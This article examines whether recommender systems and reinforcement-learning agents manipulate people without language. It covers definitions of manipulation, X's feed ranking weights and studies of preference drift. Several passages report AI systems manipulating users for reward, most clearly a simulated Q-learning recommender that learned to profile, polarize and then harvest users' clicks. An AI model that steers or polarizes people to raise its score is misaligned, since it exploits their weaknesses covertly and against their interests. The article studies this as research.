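# Manipulation without language: how recommender systems and reinforcement-learning agents influence people

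## The claim that language is special, and what it means to manipulate without words

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence people through writing and through other kinds of action. A recommender system, the software behind the feeds of TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, chooses which items a person sees and in what order. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, may set the size and timing of a reward, or move through a space that it shares with people. The term "non-linguistic optimizer" covers such systems, which write no text. They learn to raise a score, and they act only by selecting, ordering, timing, rewarding or moving.

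Much of the worry about AI manipulation concerns large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce text of their own, and the chatbots that run on them. Some writers hold that language lets these systems influence people's minds in a way no earlier technology could. Recommender systems and reinforcement-learning agents can help test that view. If they can change what people want, choose or report without using language, then part of the danger comes from optimization itself, and language accounts for less of it than the claim suggests.

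### Who makes the claim

The strongest form of the claim holds that words can address any belief and be adapted to any listener, and that a language model has already learned to use them from its training text.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023) that a machine that masters language gains access to the material of culture, because money, human rights and religions exist through the stories people tell and the laws they write. He adds that bots can influence individuals in two ways. A person who argues online with a bot cannot change its opinions, but the bot can refine its messages until they have a good chance of changing the person's. A bot can also build intimacy, as Harari illustrates with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming in June 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari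 writes that social media competed for attention and that chatbots will compete for intimacy, which he considers the more efficient weapon. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he called AI's mastery of language an existential threat to human identity. However, one engineer's conduct is weak evidence for ranking language above other means of influence. Harari's notion of language is also so broad, covering "words, sounds or images", that it includes much of what a video feed shows, which removes the contrast between feeds and chatbots.

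Other writers emphasize adaptation. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) compares shopping chatbots with search advertisements and the rankings of online shops. A chatbot can fit its suggestions to a specific request, ask about preferences, create new needs and persuade much as a person would, whereas an advertisement or a ranking interacts little with the shopper in real time and depends on historical data. *AI Watchdog* (2026) draws a similar contrast for dark patterns, which are interface designs that exploit users' biases. In conversation, a system can generate these patterns on the fly and fit them to the person. However, that comparison is with conventional graphical interfaces, which are more static than a feed that reorders itself after every click.

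*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes an "AI Manipulation Problem", a feedback loop around one person in which a system exerts an influence, senses the reaction and adjusts. In the paper's scenario, a man in a coffeehouse overhears a virtual couple praising their new car. His attention rises when they mention the engine, so the controller steers their conversation to performance. The paper suggests that such loops could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, and it compares them to a thermostat. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that language is the source of the danger, because a thermostat works without words and the same loop could adjust song choices or reward sizes.

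Li, Jiang and Liu are more cautious in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). A feed learns from a user's choices among the items it shows, whereas an assistant receives her own description of what she fears, wants or believes, and can ask for more. The assistant can then write an answer to her latest objection, while a feed can only select existing items. Li and colleagues expect these features to tighten the feedback loop, but they present this as a hypothesis about design and do not claim a measured difference in effect.

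Some advantages that people attribute to chatbots are common to software in general. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists stamina, low cost, experience from many earlier users, and the ability to generate many replies and pick the most persuasive. A recommender does not tire either, and it works by scoring candidates and picking the best. Role play is more specific to conversation. People may trust a model that answers as a mental health professional more than its answers deserve.

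According to the argument from training text, language models can learn to manipulate by imitating examples. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels and internet text contain such examples. In a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant had argued that systems that model people are close in design to systems that manipulate them, since a system that accurately predicts human mistakes needs little change to exploit them. They thought a system trained in a virtual world that software generates by rule was much less likely to acquire a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Their mention of video suggests that data about people, not only text, makes manipulation easier to learn, and a recommender's click records are also data about people.

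### Five questions inside the claim

The claim bundles together five questions that evidence can answer separately.

1. Possibility: can a system manipulate people at all without composing language? One clear case would settle this.
2. Motive: does language give a system an incentive to manipulate, or does the incentive come from the score that its training rewards?
3. Strength: how large an effect does each channel have, a channel being the kind of action through which a system affects a person? Language models can out-persuade paid humans, as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found for one model, but a comparison with human persuaders says nothing about feeds.
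4. Reach: over what range of beliefs and actions does a channel work? A feed can show only what its catalogue holds, while a sentence can mention anything.
5. Data: how much experience with people does a system need before it has the skill? A language model starts from text. A non-linguistic optimizer may have to find out by trial, on real people or simulated ones.

The answers may differ. For example, language could contribute nothing to motive but a great deal to reach. There is also a risk of letting definitions decide whether manipulation without language is possible. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows a textbook definition of persuasion as intentional, non-coercive, symbolic action, typically language. A system that only times rewards can hardly persuade in that sense, but this doesn't settle whether it can manipulate.

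### How recommenders and reinforcement-learning agents choose

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. An agent, the system that learns, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy so that rewards grow. The standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, R, T, γ⟩. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, fill in its parts for a media feed:

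- S is the set of states. A state might hold click counts for n categories of content over m periods, such as the last hour, six hours and day.
- A is the set of actions. An action recommends one item or a bundle of items.
- R is the reward function. Designers usually compute it from engagement, the observable use of a service, such as clicks or likes.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
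- γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count against immediate ones.

The user is represented in T, because her reactions help determine which state follows which action. If her tastes change after a recommendation, the agent can learn that pattern like any other. The formalism does not exclude her tastes from what the agent may change.

At time t the agent tries to maximize the sum r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) and so on. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and counts only the next reward, while an agent with γ near 1 is long-horizon. Suppose the reward is minutes watched. Video A is watched for 5 minutes today and leaves every later visit at 5 minutes, while video B is watched for only 3 minutes today but gives the viewer a taste that raises every later visit to 6. A myopic agent shows A. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 for A and 3 + 0.9 × 6/(1 − 0.9) = 57 for B, so a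 long-horizon agent shows B. B has the higher total whenever γ is above 2/3. It can overtake A because it causes a preference shift, which is a change in what the viewer would choose or value, caused by what the system showed her.

A feed can also run without any planning. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, relays a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which recommendation has four stages. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts what may be millions of items to around 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Ranking gives each of these a score for predicted engagement, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance when one creator holds all the top places. A simplified scoring formula looks like this:

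Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

With these weights, a 5% chance of a share adds 0.5 to a post's value, as much as a 50% chance of a like. A 10% chance of being clickbait subtracts 1 point. The formula includes negative terms because no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Platforms predict engagement from how similar users responded to similar posts, and past behaviour counts most in deciding which users are similar.

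### From selected sentences to wordless action

Recommenders write nothing themselves, but many feeds carry text that people wrote, which complicates much of the evidence. If a news feed shows a reader forty articles against a new tax and she turns against it, the arguments came from journalists, and the software selected which ones she saw. It could do this by predicting what she would click, without understanding language. The cases therefore fall along a scale, according to how much of the influence depends on language.

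| What the system chooses | Example | Where language enters |
|---|---|---|
| Text that people wrote | A feed of news articles or posts | Human authors supply the arguments |
| Images, music and video | A feed of short videos | Speech and captions in some items |
| Timing and reward | Notifications, points, the automatic queuing of a next task | A short label, or nothing |
| Movement | An agent that blocks or opens a path in a shared space | Nowhere |

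Findings from the bottom of the table show most clearly whether manipulation without language is possible, because no human author could have caused the effect. Findings from the top concern the services that billions of people use, but they leave open how much of the effect comes from the writers. Selecting from a large enough stock of text also begins to resemble writing, since one post among millions may address a reader's particular doubt almost as if somebody had written it for her. However, a recommender cannot answer an objection that nothing in its catalogue already answers.

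Real cases fall under more than one row of the table. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off, such as one saying they were $10 short of earning $330. The message is a trivial piece of language, and the pressure comes from its timing and from people's preoccupation with goals, even arbitrary ones.

### Competing definitions of manipulation

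Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. They distinguish it from persuasion, which openly appeals to a person's capacity to decide, and from coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. A manager at a car dealership who offers overtime pay persuades her sales team, and one who threatens their jobs coerces them. In both cases the team knows how she is influencing them. If she makes the threat without the authority to fire anyone, she manipulates them. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people decide, but only the hiddenness is necessary. They are likely to be more effective the more closely they target one person's weakness.

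Manipulation requires neither false beliefs nor bad outcomes. In one of the article's examples, a man who loves martinis agrees that he should not spend the evening drinking. His friends, without telling him why, share articles about alcohol and weight gain where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though he does what he thought best. The friends influence him by choosing what he reads, as a feed does, without arguing anything in their own words.

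Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation, and Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to relapse in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist and gives in to bad reasons. Cass Sunstein's objection is a bigger problem when applied to software. He asks what has to stay hidden, since a smoker who looks at a graphic health warning does not know the psychology that makes it effective. The reply is that people need only a roughly correct idea of why an influence is there, and smokers have one. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, that idea would be wrong and the public could rightly feel manipulated. By the same standard, a user has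 the wrong idea if she believes that her feed shows what she likes when it shows what keeps her watching.

The definition also requires that somebody intend the influence to be hidden, a condition that fits trained systems badly. An engineer may ask only for more watch time and never learn how the system obtains it. Carroll and colleagues discuss manipulation that no designer intended and describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ.

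- Incentive. A behaviour is incentivized if it would raise the score in training, whether or not the system has learned it. Researchers look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, graphs of what an agent can affect and gain by affecting.
- Intent. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This implies nothing about a mind. One proposed test asks whether the agent had alternatives and whether, by its own model of the world, none of them promised more. The test is hard to apply to agents that hold no readable model.
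- Covertness. This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm. On one account an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it, which calls for a baseline. For a feed the baseline could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

Each axis causes problems when a definition relies on it. If all intentional influence is manipulation, then a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning manipulates its students, even those who asked for this. If harm is required, someone has to decide which changes of belief are harmful, and that decision will be political. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness only as a good proxy, and one that can backfire. The hidden-influence view is still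 in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of manipulation. They require that the person's response benefit the agent, which an observer can often check against the agent's objective function. Carroll and colleagues object that checking only the objective can miss a language model that imitates manipulative text in its training data. This matters for the question of motive because such manipulation does not depend on rewards from users.

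Brown's account of authenticity, though not about manipulation, supplies a different test, based on the person's own view of her desires. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he distinguishes first-order desires, what people spontaneously want, from second-order desires, what they want to want. For example, someone may want to watch another video but wish she didn't. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behavioural signals, and a click reveals little about whether the person endorses the desire behind it.

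### One feed, several verdicts

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a video service's recommender, if trained on minutes watched, could come to exploit the sunk-cost fallacy, people's reluctance to abandon something they have already put time into. It would nudge viewers into a long series, and they would continue because they had already watched so much of it. Suppose this happens, each next episode starts automatically, and one viewer ends up watching two more hours a week, which she regrets.

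Susser and colleagues would probably not call the automatic start manipulative. They examined the same feature at Uber, whose app lines up the next ride before the current one ends, and compared it to the queues of streaming services such as Netflix. Drivers likely understand what is happening and may feel pressured without feeling tricked, so the practice is not obviously manipulative. They reached a similar judgment about Uber's log-off messages, which were neither hidden nor significantly targeted, though messages timed to a driver's unpaid bills would be a different case. The choice of series seems more manipulative, because it exploits this viewer's weakness without her knowledge. But if nobody at the company meant to hide anything, the feed does not meet the condition of intent and so does not count as manipulative.

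If Kenton and colleagues' criterion is applied to a feed instead of a conversation, the engineers' lack of intent is no defence, because the viewer's extra hours raise the system's score whatever they meant. Of the four axes, incentive is clear and covertness is considerable. Intent depends on whether the system planned for the extra hours or reached them by chance. Harm depends on the baseline, because without this service she might have spent the time on a rival with a more compulsive feed. The feed fails Brown's test, and a notice explaining the ranking would not change that, since she would still be watching more than she wishes she wanted to. Under the same policy, another viewer who is learning Spanish from the same series may endorse every hour.

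A definition of manipulation by machines should rely on what an observer has some hope of checking. Manipulation is then influence that a system has an incentive to exert and that works covertly or against what the person would endorse. This definition does not require intent, so no one has to read plans out of a neural network. It does not require harm either, which avoids the dispute over baselines. Because either covertness or lack of endorsement is enough, it includes open pressure that the person resents, such as the automatic queue. The feed meets both conditions with the regretful viewer. The Spanish learner is a harder case because he endorses the hours he spent watching but does not know why the series reached him, so the feed counts as manipulating him only because its influence is covert.

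The definition is broad enough to count an incentivized act as manipulation even when a system performs it by accident while exploring, and Carroll and colleagues consider a standard of that kind somewhat too lax. A language model that copies manipulative passages from its training text meets the definition only if a lower prediction error counts as a gain, which their wording of "incentive" allows.

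## How ranking by predicted engagement changes users without any planning

A myopic recommender, one rewarded only for a user's immediate response, can still change her tastes because it chooses what she sees and then learns from how she reacts.

### One cycle of a feed

1. The service logs what each user did with the posts on her screen.
2. A model trained on those logs predicts how likely she is to respond to a new post in each of several ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
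3. A formula combines the predictions into a weighted sum.
4. The software sorts the candidate posts by that sum and shows her the top ones.
5. The service records her reactions.
6. The operator retrains the model on the enlarged log, and the cycle starts again.

If p_k(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on item i, and w_k is the weight of that action, the item's score is

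score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + w_n·p_n(u, i)

The model learns the probabilities, and the operator sets the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that the social network X published the weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. They include the following:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
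| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not a count of past actions. X's developers added a correction explaining this the day after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

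In an invented example, a viewer would like post A with probability 0.10, reply with 0.01, copy the link with 0.002 and report it with 0.00005. The post scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.0117, or about 0.128. Post B irritates her, so she is less likely to like it (0.04) and twice as likely to report it (0.0001), but more likely to reply (0.03), perhaps to argue. She is just as likely to copy the link, so B scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.0234, or about 0.187, and appears above A.

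X then adjusts the scores. It lowers them for repeated posts by the same author and multiplies them by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. It also spreads similar posts apart. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions per post. The predictions that it and Antipov describe are about what the viewer will do with the post in front of her. Following an author also affects her later feeds, but the formula gives weight only to the predicted follow, so it is myopic in that respect.

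According to JOPR, the model also takes the viewer's recent actions as input, so her feed can change before any retraining. The weights are from August 2026 and may change, since platforms adjust such numbers often, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted about an earlier release. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X left out of the release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

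### How a small lead grows

Suppose a user has a 0.52 chance of clicking on topic A and a 0.48 chance of clicking on topic B. The software always shows the topic she is more likely to click on, and each showing raises her chance of clicking on that topic by 0.02. After one round, her chance for A is 0.54, so the software shows A again. After ten rounds, it is 0.72, while her chance for B is still 0.48. Another user, who started at 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, has seen only B, and her chance for B has risen to 0.72. The two users' chances of clicking on A differed by 0.04 at the start and now differ by 0.24.

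In every round the software chose the option most likely to get a click. If her tastes had stayed fixed, ten showings of A would have brought 5.2 clicks on average. Because her tastes drifted, the average was 6.1, although no part of the software represents that change or is designed to cause it.

The result depends on the assumption that seeing a topic makes her like it more. If she instead tires of what she sees, and each showing lowers her liking for that topic by 0.02, the same rule shows A twice, which ties the topics at 0.48, and then alternates between them. After ten rounds, both are at 0.40.

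### When interest runs to an extreme

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out which assumptions lead to runaway drift. They write μ_t(a) for a user's interest in an item or category a at time t, and let this number grow without limit in either direction. The user's interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from where they started keeps exceeding any bound, even if it shrinks in between. They are strongly degenerate if, for any bound, the distance eventually stays above it.

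In the simplest version, the software keeps showing one item, and the user's interest in it, μ, follows the rule μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)·μ_t + b. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the user sees the item.

When chance is added, weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some probability of rising when it is above some threshold, and some probability of falling when it is below it. An interest that wanders at random and usually returns to its starting point can meet this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is not a reason for concern. Strong degeneracy requires more. Each step must be limited in size, and at the extremes the average step must move interest further out by at least some fixed amount.

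Jiang and colleagues also simulated one user choosing among 100 items over 5,000 steps, with five items on display at each step. A click moved her interest in an item by up to 0.01 in one direction, and a showing without a click moved it equally far in the other. They compared five recommenders:

- One knew which items reinforced her interest fastest and showed those. Her interests drifted fastest under this one.
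- One knew her current interests exactly and showed the highest, as a perfectly accurate myopic ranker would. It came second.
- Two used standard methods that learn from clicks while trying out uncertain items, Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule. They came third and fourth.
- One chose at random, which produced the slowest drift.

Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to five. Accurate prediction, which engineers usually aim for, did not prevent this. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed ranker even sped up the drift, because the ranker then happened to show items in which her interest grew faster than in her initial favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

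The theory implies that the remedy is to limit how often anyone sees the same item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. When the catalogue grew in proportion to the number of steps, drift stopped under the random recommender and both learning methods, but continued under the two recommenders that had perfect information. X's feed already drops posts that a user has seen and, Antipov reports, posts older than 48 hours, so no single post can return forever. It also lifts some posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth place. But a topic can still keep returning, because new posts about A add no new topics, however many there are.

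### Similar behaviour with unchanged tastes

A log can fill up with topic A even if nobody's taste has changed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences stay fixed. Each user knows most of what an item is worth to her, but she also favours items near the top of the list. Her attraction to an item at rank n is its known value multiplied by n^(−0.8), so the known value of the tenth item must be about 6.3 times that of the first for her to choose it instead.

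A service places an item first, a user picks it partly for that reason, and the service then uses her choice as evidence of her taste in the next round of training. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding. When they trained each recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to normal. When they retrained it in every round, every recommender except a random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching gain in the value users got from them. Users who got less value also tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data reduced the similarity and raised the value.

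These users would return to their old choices if the ranking disappeared. The feed has changed what they do without shifting their preferences, and someone reading a click log cannot tell them apart from the user who drifted to 0.72.

Measurement error alone can also make a recommender underserve minority tastes. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a recommender that is designed to give people what they like but has only a noisy signal of who likes what. If the noise affects the majority and minority symmetrically, the minority's content gets at most the minority's share of the population, and it can get much less. For example, with a 10% minority and normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is half the distance between the groups' average signals, about 6% of recommendations in the model go to minority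 content, and fewer than half of the minority receive what they prefer. With asymmetric noise, minority content can get up to twice the minority's share of the population. If exposure also increases interest, errors that underserve the minority would pull its members towards the majority's taste.

### What later models changed

Jiang and colleagues assumed that users and items are independent of each other. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this contradicts collaborative filtering, which infers one person's taste from the behaviour of others. It also describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who looked for a point at which preferences no longer change in response to recommendations. Their solution applies only to matrix factorization, which represents users and items as short lists of numbers.

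In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past sessions to learn how users' tastes change, replacing hand-written rules. The model predicts each user's next choice from what they previously saw and chose, and can estimate how their preferences would shift under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. The researchers tested it on simulated users because they needed to read the users' preferences directly. These simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect the feed to offer.

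A myopic recommender drew the simulated users towards one region of taste, though less strongly than a recommender that planned ahead. The items users chose under the myopic feed scored 5.71 when judged by their tastes at each moment, but only 1.99 when judged by the tastes they had started with. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built the environment so that users with certain tastes behave more predictably and are easier to engage, and they warn that real settings may lack this property.

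They compare each recommender with one that shows random items, which helps separate the ranker's influence from change that would have happened anyway. They call the drift under random items "natural". In the two-topic example, a recommender that showed each topic five times would leave the user at 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. By that standard, ranking accounts for half of A's rise from 0.52 to 0.72, and the other half would have happened if both topics had been shown equally.

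### When a displayed number moves people's ratings

Simulated users change in whatever way the programmer decides, but experiments with real people can test how they respond when the item stays the same and only a number beside it changes. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had users of the film site MovieLens re-rate some films they had rated before. Beside some of these, the site showed a predicted rating that the researchers had set above or below the user's earlier one. People's new ratings shifted towards the displayed number whether or not it was accurate, although they could tell when a system distorted its predictions.

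Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of their three experiments, participants saw a system's rating of a television programme, watched the programme and immediately rated it themselves. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, pulling participants' own ratings towards it. The strength of this effect depended on how reliable participants believed the system to be. The third experiment varied how much the displayed rating was distorted for each participant, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the distortion.

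Because the number contained no argument or description, these experiments show influence without persuasive language more clearly than most studies of feeds. However, they measure only what people reported, and someone who is unsure may move her rating towards a number that looks reliable without enjoying the programme any more. The distinction between reported ratings and actual enjoyment may not always be sharp, since psychological research cited by Brown suggests that people construct some preferences only when asked.

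Ratings also train the next prediction, which could create another loop. Suppose viewers would give a film 3 stars if they saw no prediction, the site displays 4, and each viewer moves three-tenths of the way from 3 towards the displayed number. The first viewer gives 3.3. If the site displays 3.3 next, the second viewer gives 3.09. The error shrinks because each viewer moves only part of the way. Anchoring of this strength delays the correction of a wrong prediction but does not cause the runaway growth seen in the two-topic example.

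### What a click leaves out

A recommender with perfect data on clicks could still be wrong about what its users want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a person with inconsistent preferences. Her reflective side cares about the lasting value of what she watches, but her impulsive side can keep her watching against that judgement. The platform in their model aims to maximize her welfare but can observe only her engagement.

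Whether higher engagement makes a user happier depends on how the platform obtained it. She may watch longer because it found videos she values more, and be glad she did, or because it found videos that are harder to stop watching, and regret it. Watch time rises in both cases, so an experiment that measures only watch time cannot distinguish them. More data would not help. If she clicks on celebrity gossip 60% of the time and on lectures 50% of the time, a larger log would make those percentages more precise, but it would not show that she wishes she had chosen the lectures.

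X's formula includes some signs of disapproval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay welcomed the high weight that Twitter's earlier formula gave to negative feedback, because it lets people teach the software what they don't want. But such feedback applies to one post or author at a time, so it may not capture the regret of someone who spent a whole evening watching videos and found nothing wrong with any of them.

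Drift can widen this gap. If topic A is the gossip, each showing strengthens an interest she would rather not have, and the rising click rate makes the ranker's estimate look better founded.

### Whether unplanned drift is manipulation

Under the definition adopted earlier, drift is manipulation only if it is incentivized and also covert or unendorsed. Drift is usually covert, and publishing the code does little to change that, because people can learn from X's weights how it ranks a post but not how a month of such rankings changes a reader. But a myopic ranker has no incentive to cause drift. It shows A because A is likely to get a click now. The extra 0.02 of interest comes after that click and adds nothing to the score the ranker maximizes, so the change in taste is a side effect and not manipulation.

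If the ranker puts gossip first because a user finds it hard to resist, its influence on her click raises the score and goes against what she endorses. That meets the definition of manipulation even if her tastes don't change. A myopic feed can therefore manipulate what people do now while accidentally changing what they will want later.

The company is arguably responsible for the drift, since it profits from the 6.1 clicks whether or not its software planned for them, and once it knows about the drift, leaving the ranker unchanged is a choice. But the company's responsibility does not give the ranker an incentive that its objective lacks. The distinction also matters for remedies. Making a recommender myopic removes its incentive to change people, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that such systems can still influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

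In the two-topic example, a recommender that planned ahead would also show A ten times, so we could not tell from the user's final tastes whether her recommender had planned ahead.

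## How planning ahead makes changing the user profitable

To change a user so that she clicks more next week, a recommender may have to give up clicks today by showing her posts she is unlikely to click on. Only a long-horizon recommender has a reason to do this, because a myopic one doesn't count next week's clicks.

### What an unwelcome post costs and returns

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a left-leaning user sees thirty political posts in a row. She clicks on a left-leaning post with probability 0.4 and on an opposing post with probability 0.1. Each opposing post also annoys her and multiplies her probability of clicking on later left-leaning posts by 1.1.

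A myopic recommender shows her thirty aligned posts and gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. A long-horizon recommender might show six opposing posts first. Those bring in only 0.6 clicks, but they raise her probability of clicking an aligned post to 0.4 × 1.1⁶, or about 0.709. The 24 aligned posts that follow then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of about 17.6.

The first opposing post gives up 0.3 clicks, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1, and adds 0.04 clicks to each later aligned post. It therefore increases total clicks only if at least eight aligned posts follow. Further opposing posts give up more, because by then an aligned post would earn more clicks. The sixth gives up 0.544 clicks and adds 0.064 to each later aligned post, so at least nine must follow. The long-horizon recommender's running total doesn't overtake the myopic one's until the twelfth post.

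In a feed with no fixed end, the value of future gains depends on the discount factor γ instead of the number of posts remaining. If aligned posts follow forever, the first opposing post raises discounted future reward by 0.04 × γ/(1 − γ). This gain exceeds the immediate loss of 0.3 when γ is above about 0.88. Below that value, the recommender does best by showing this user only aligned posts.

The calculation doesn't depend on the content of the posts. A program that only counts clicks could learn the plan if it had data from enough users who had been through something similar.

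### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a plan by itself. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's opinions or interests because this raises later engagement. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a consistently left-wing source, a centrist one and a right-wing one.

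The agent's state consists of six counts: for each of the three sources, how many posts it has recommended so far and how many of those the user clicked. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.999, a click on the last post counts almost as much as a click on the first. The agent can only infer the user's actual click probabilities, θ^L, θ^C and θ^R, from the counts.

A user is left-wing if θ^L is the largest of the three. When such a user receives a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts changes by the rule

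θ^L(t + 1) = min(p · θ^L(t), 0.75)

and the mirror image of this rule applies to right-wing users. The polarization factor p is a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the limit of 0.75 as arbitrary. They added it because users who click on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic. They based the rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to many opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. But more polarized attitudes need not lead to more clicks, and the rule assumes that they do.

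This makes changing the user less profitable than in the invented example. At the average factor, the first opposing post adds 0.022 clicks to each later aligned post, so it increases total clicks only if at least 14 aligned posts follow. Even so, a recommender given a user's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 from the start would get the most clicks by showing about ten opposing posts and then twenty aligned ones. It would get between 14 and 15 clicks, compared with 12 for a recommender that didn't try to change her.

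The agent had to discover this without knowing whom it was dealing with. In training, each episode began with a user drawn at random from five:

| Simulated user | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

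Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating, for every state s and action a, the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An opposing post usually brings no click, but it leads to states in which aligned posts get more clicks than before. Over many episodes, the higher value of those states raises the entry for the opposing post.

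They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. Profiling. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the recommender mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's clicks indicated which kind of user she was.
2. Polarizing. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although she was unlikely to click on them.
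3. Harvesting. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same sequence with the sides reversed. The policy showed the centrist posts in proportion to his initial preferences, because the update rule never applies to him and no recommendation can raise his later clicks. He is a useful control, since the algorithm, the reward and γ were the same for all users. The polarizing phase appeared only for users whose later clicks it could raise. These included new users the agent had not been trained on, such as one on the far left with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

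A much simpler policy, which recommended posts at random for the first ten steps and then always chose the source with the best click rate so far, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm converged on polarizing users each time they retrained it, even though other policies earned about as much. The simpler policy can also change users by accident, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing source, enough to raise a strong left user's probability from 0.40 to about 0.47. The similar rewards also suggest that, in this environment at least, an operator who prohibited the polarizing plan would have lost little.

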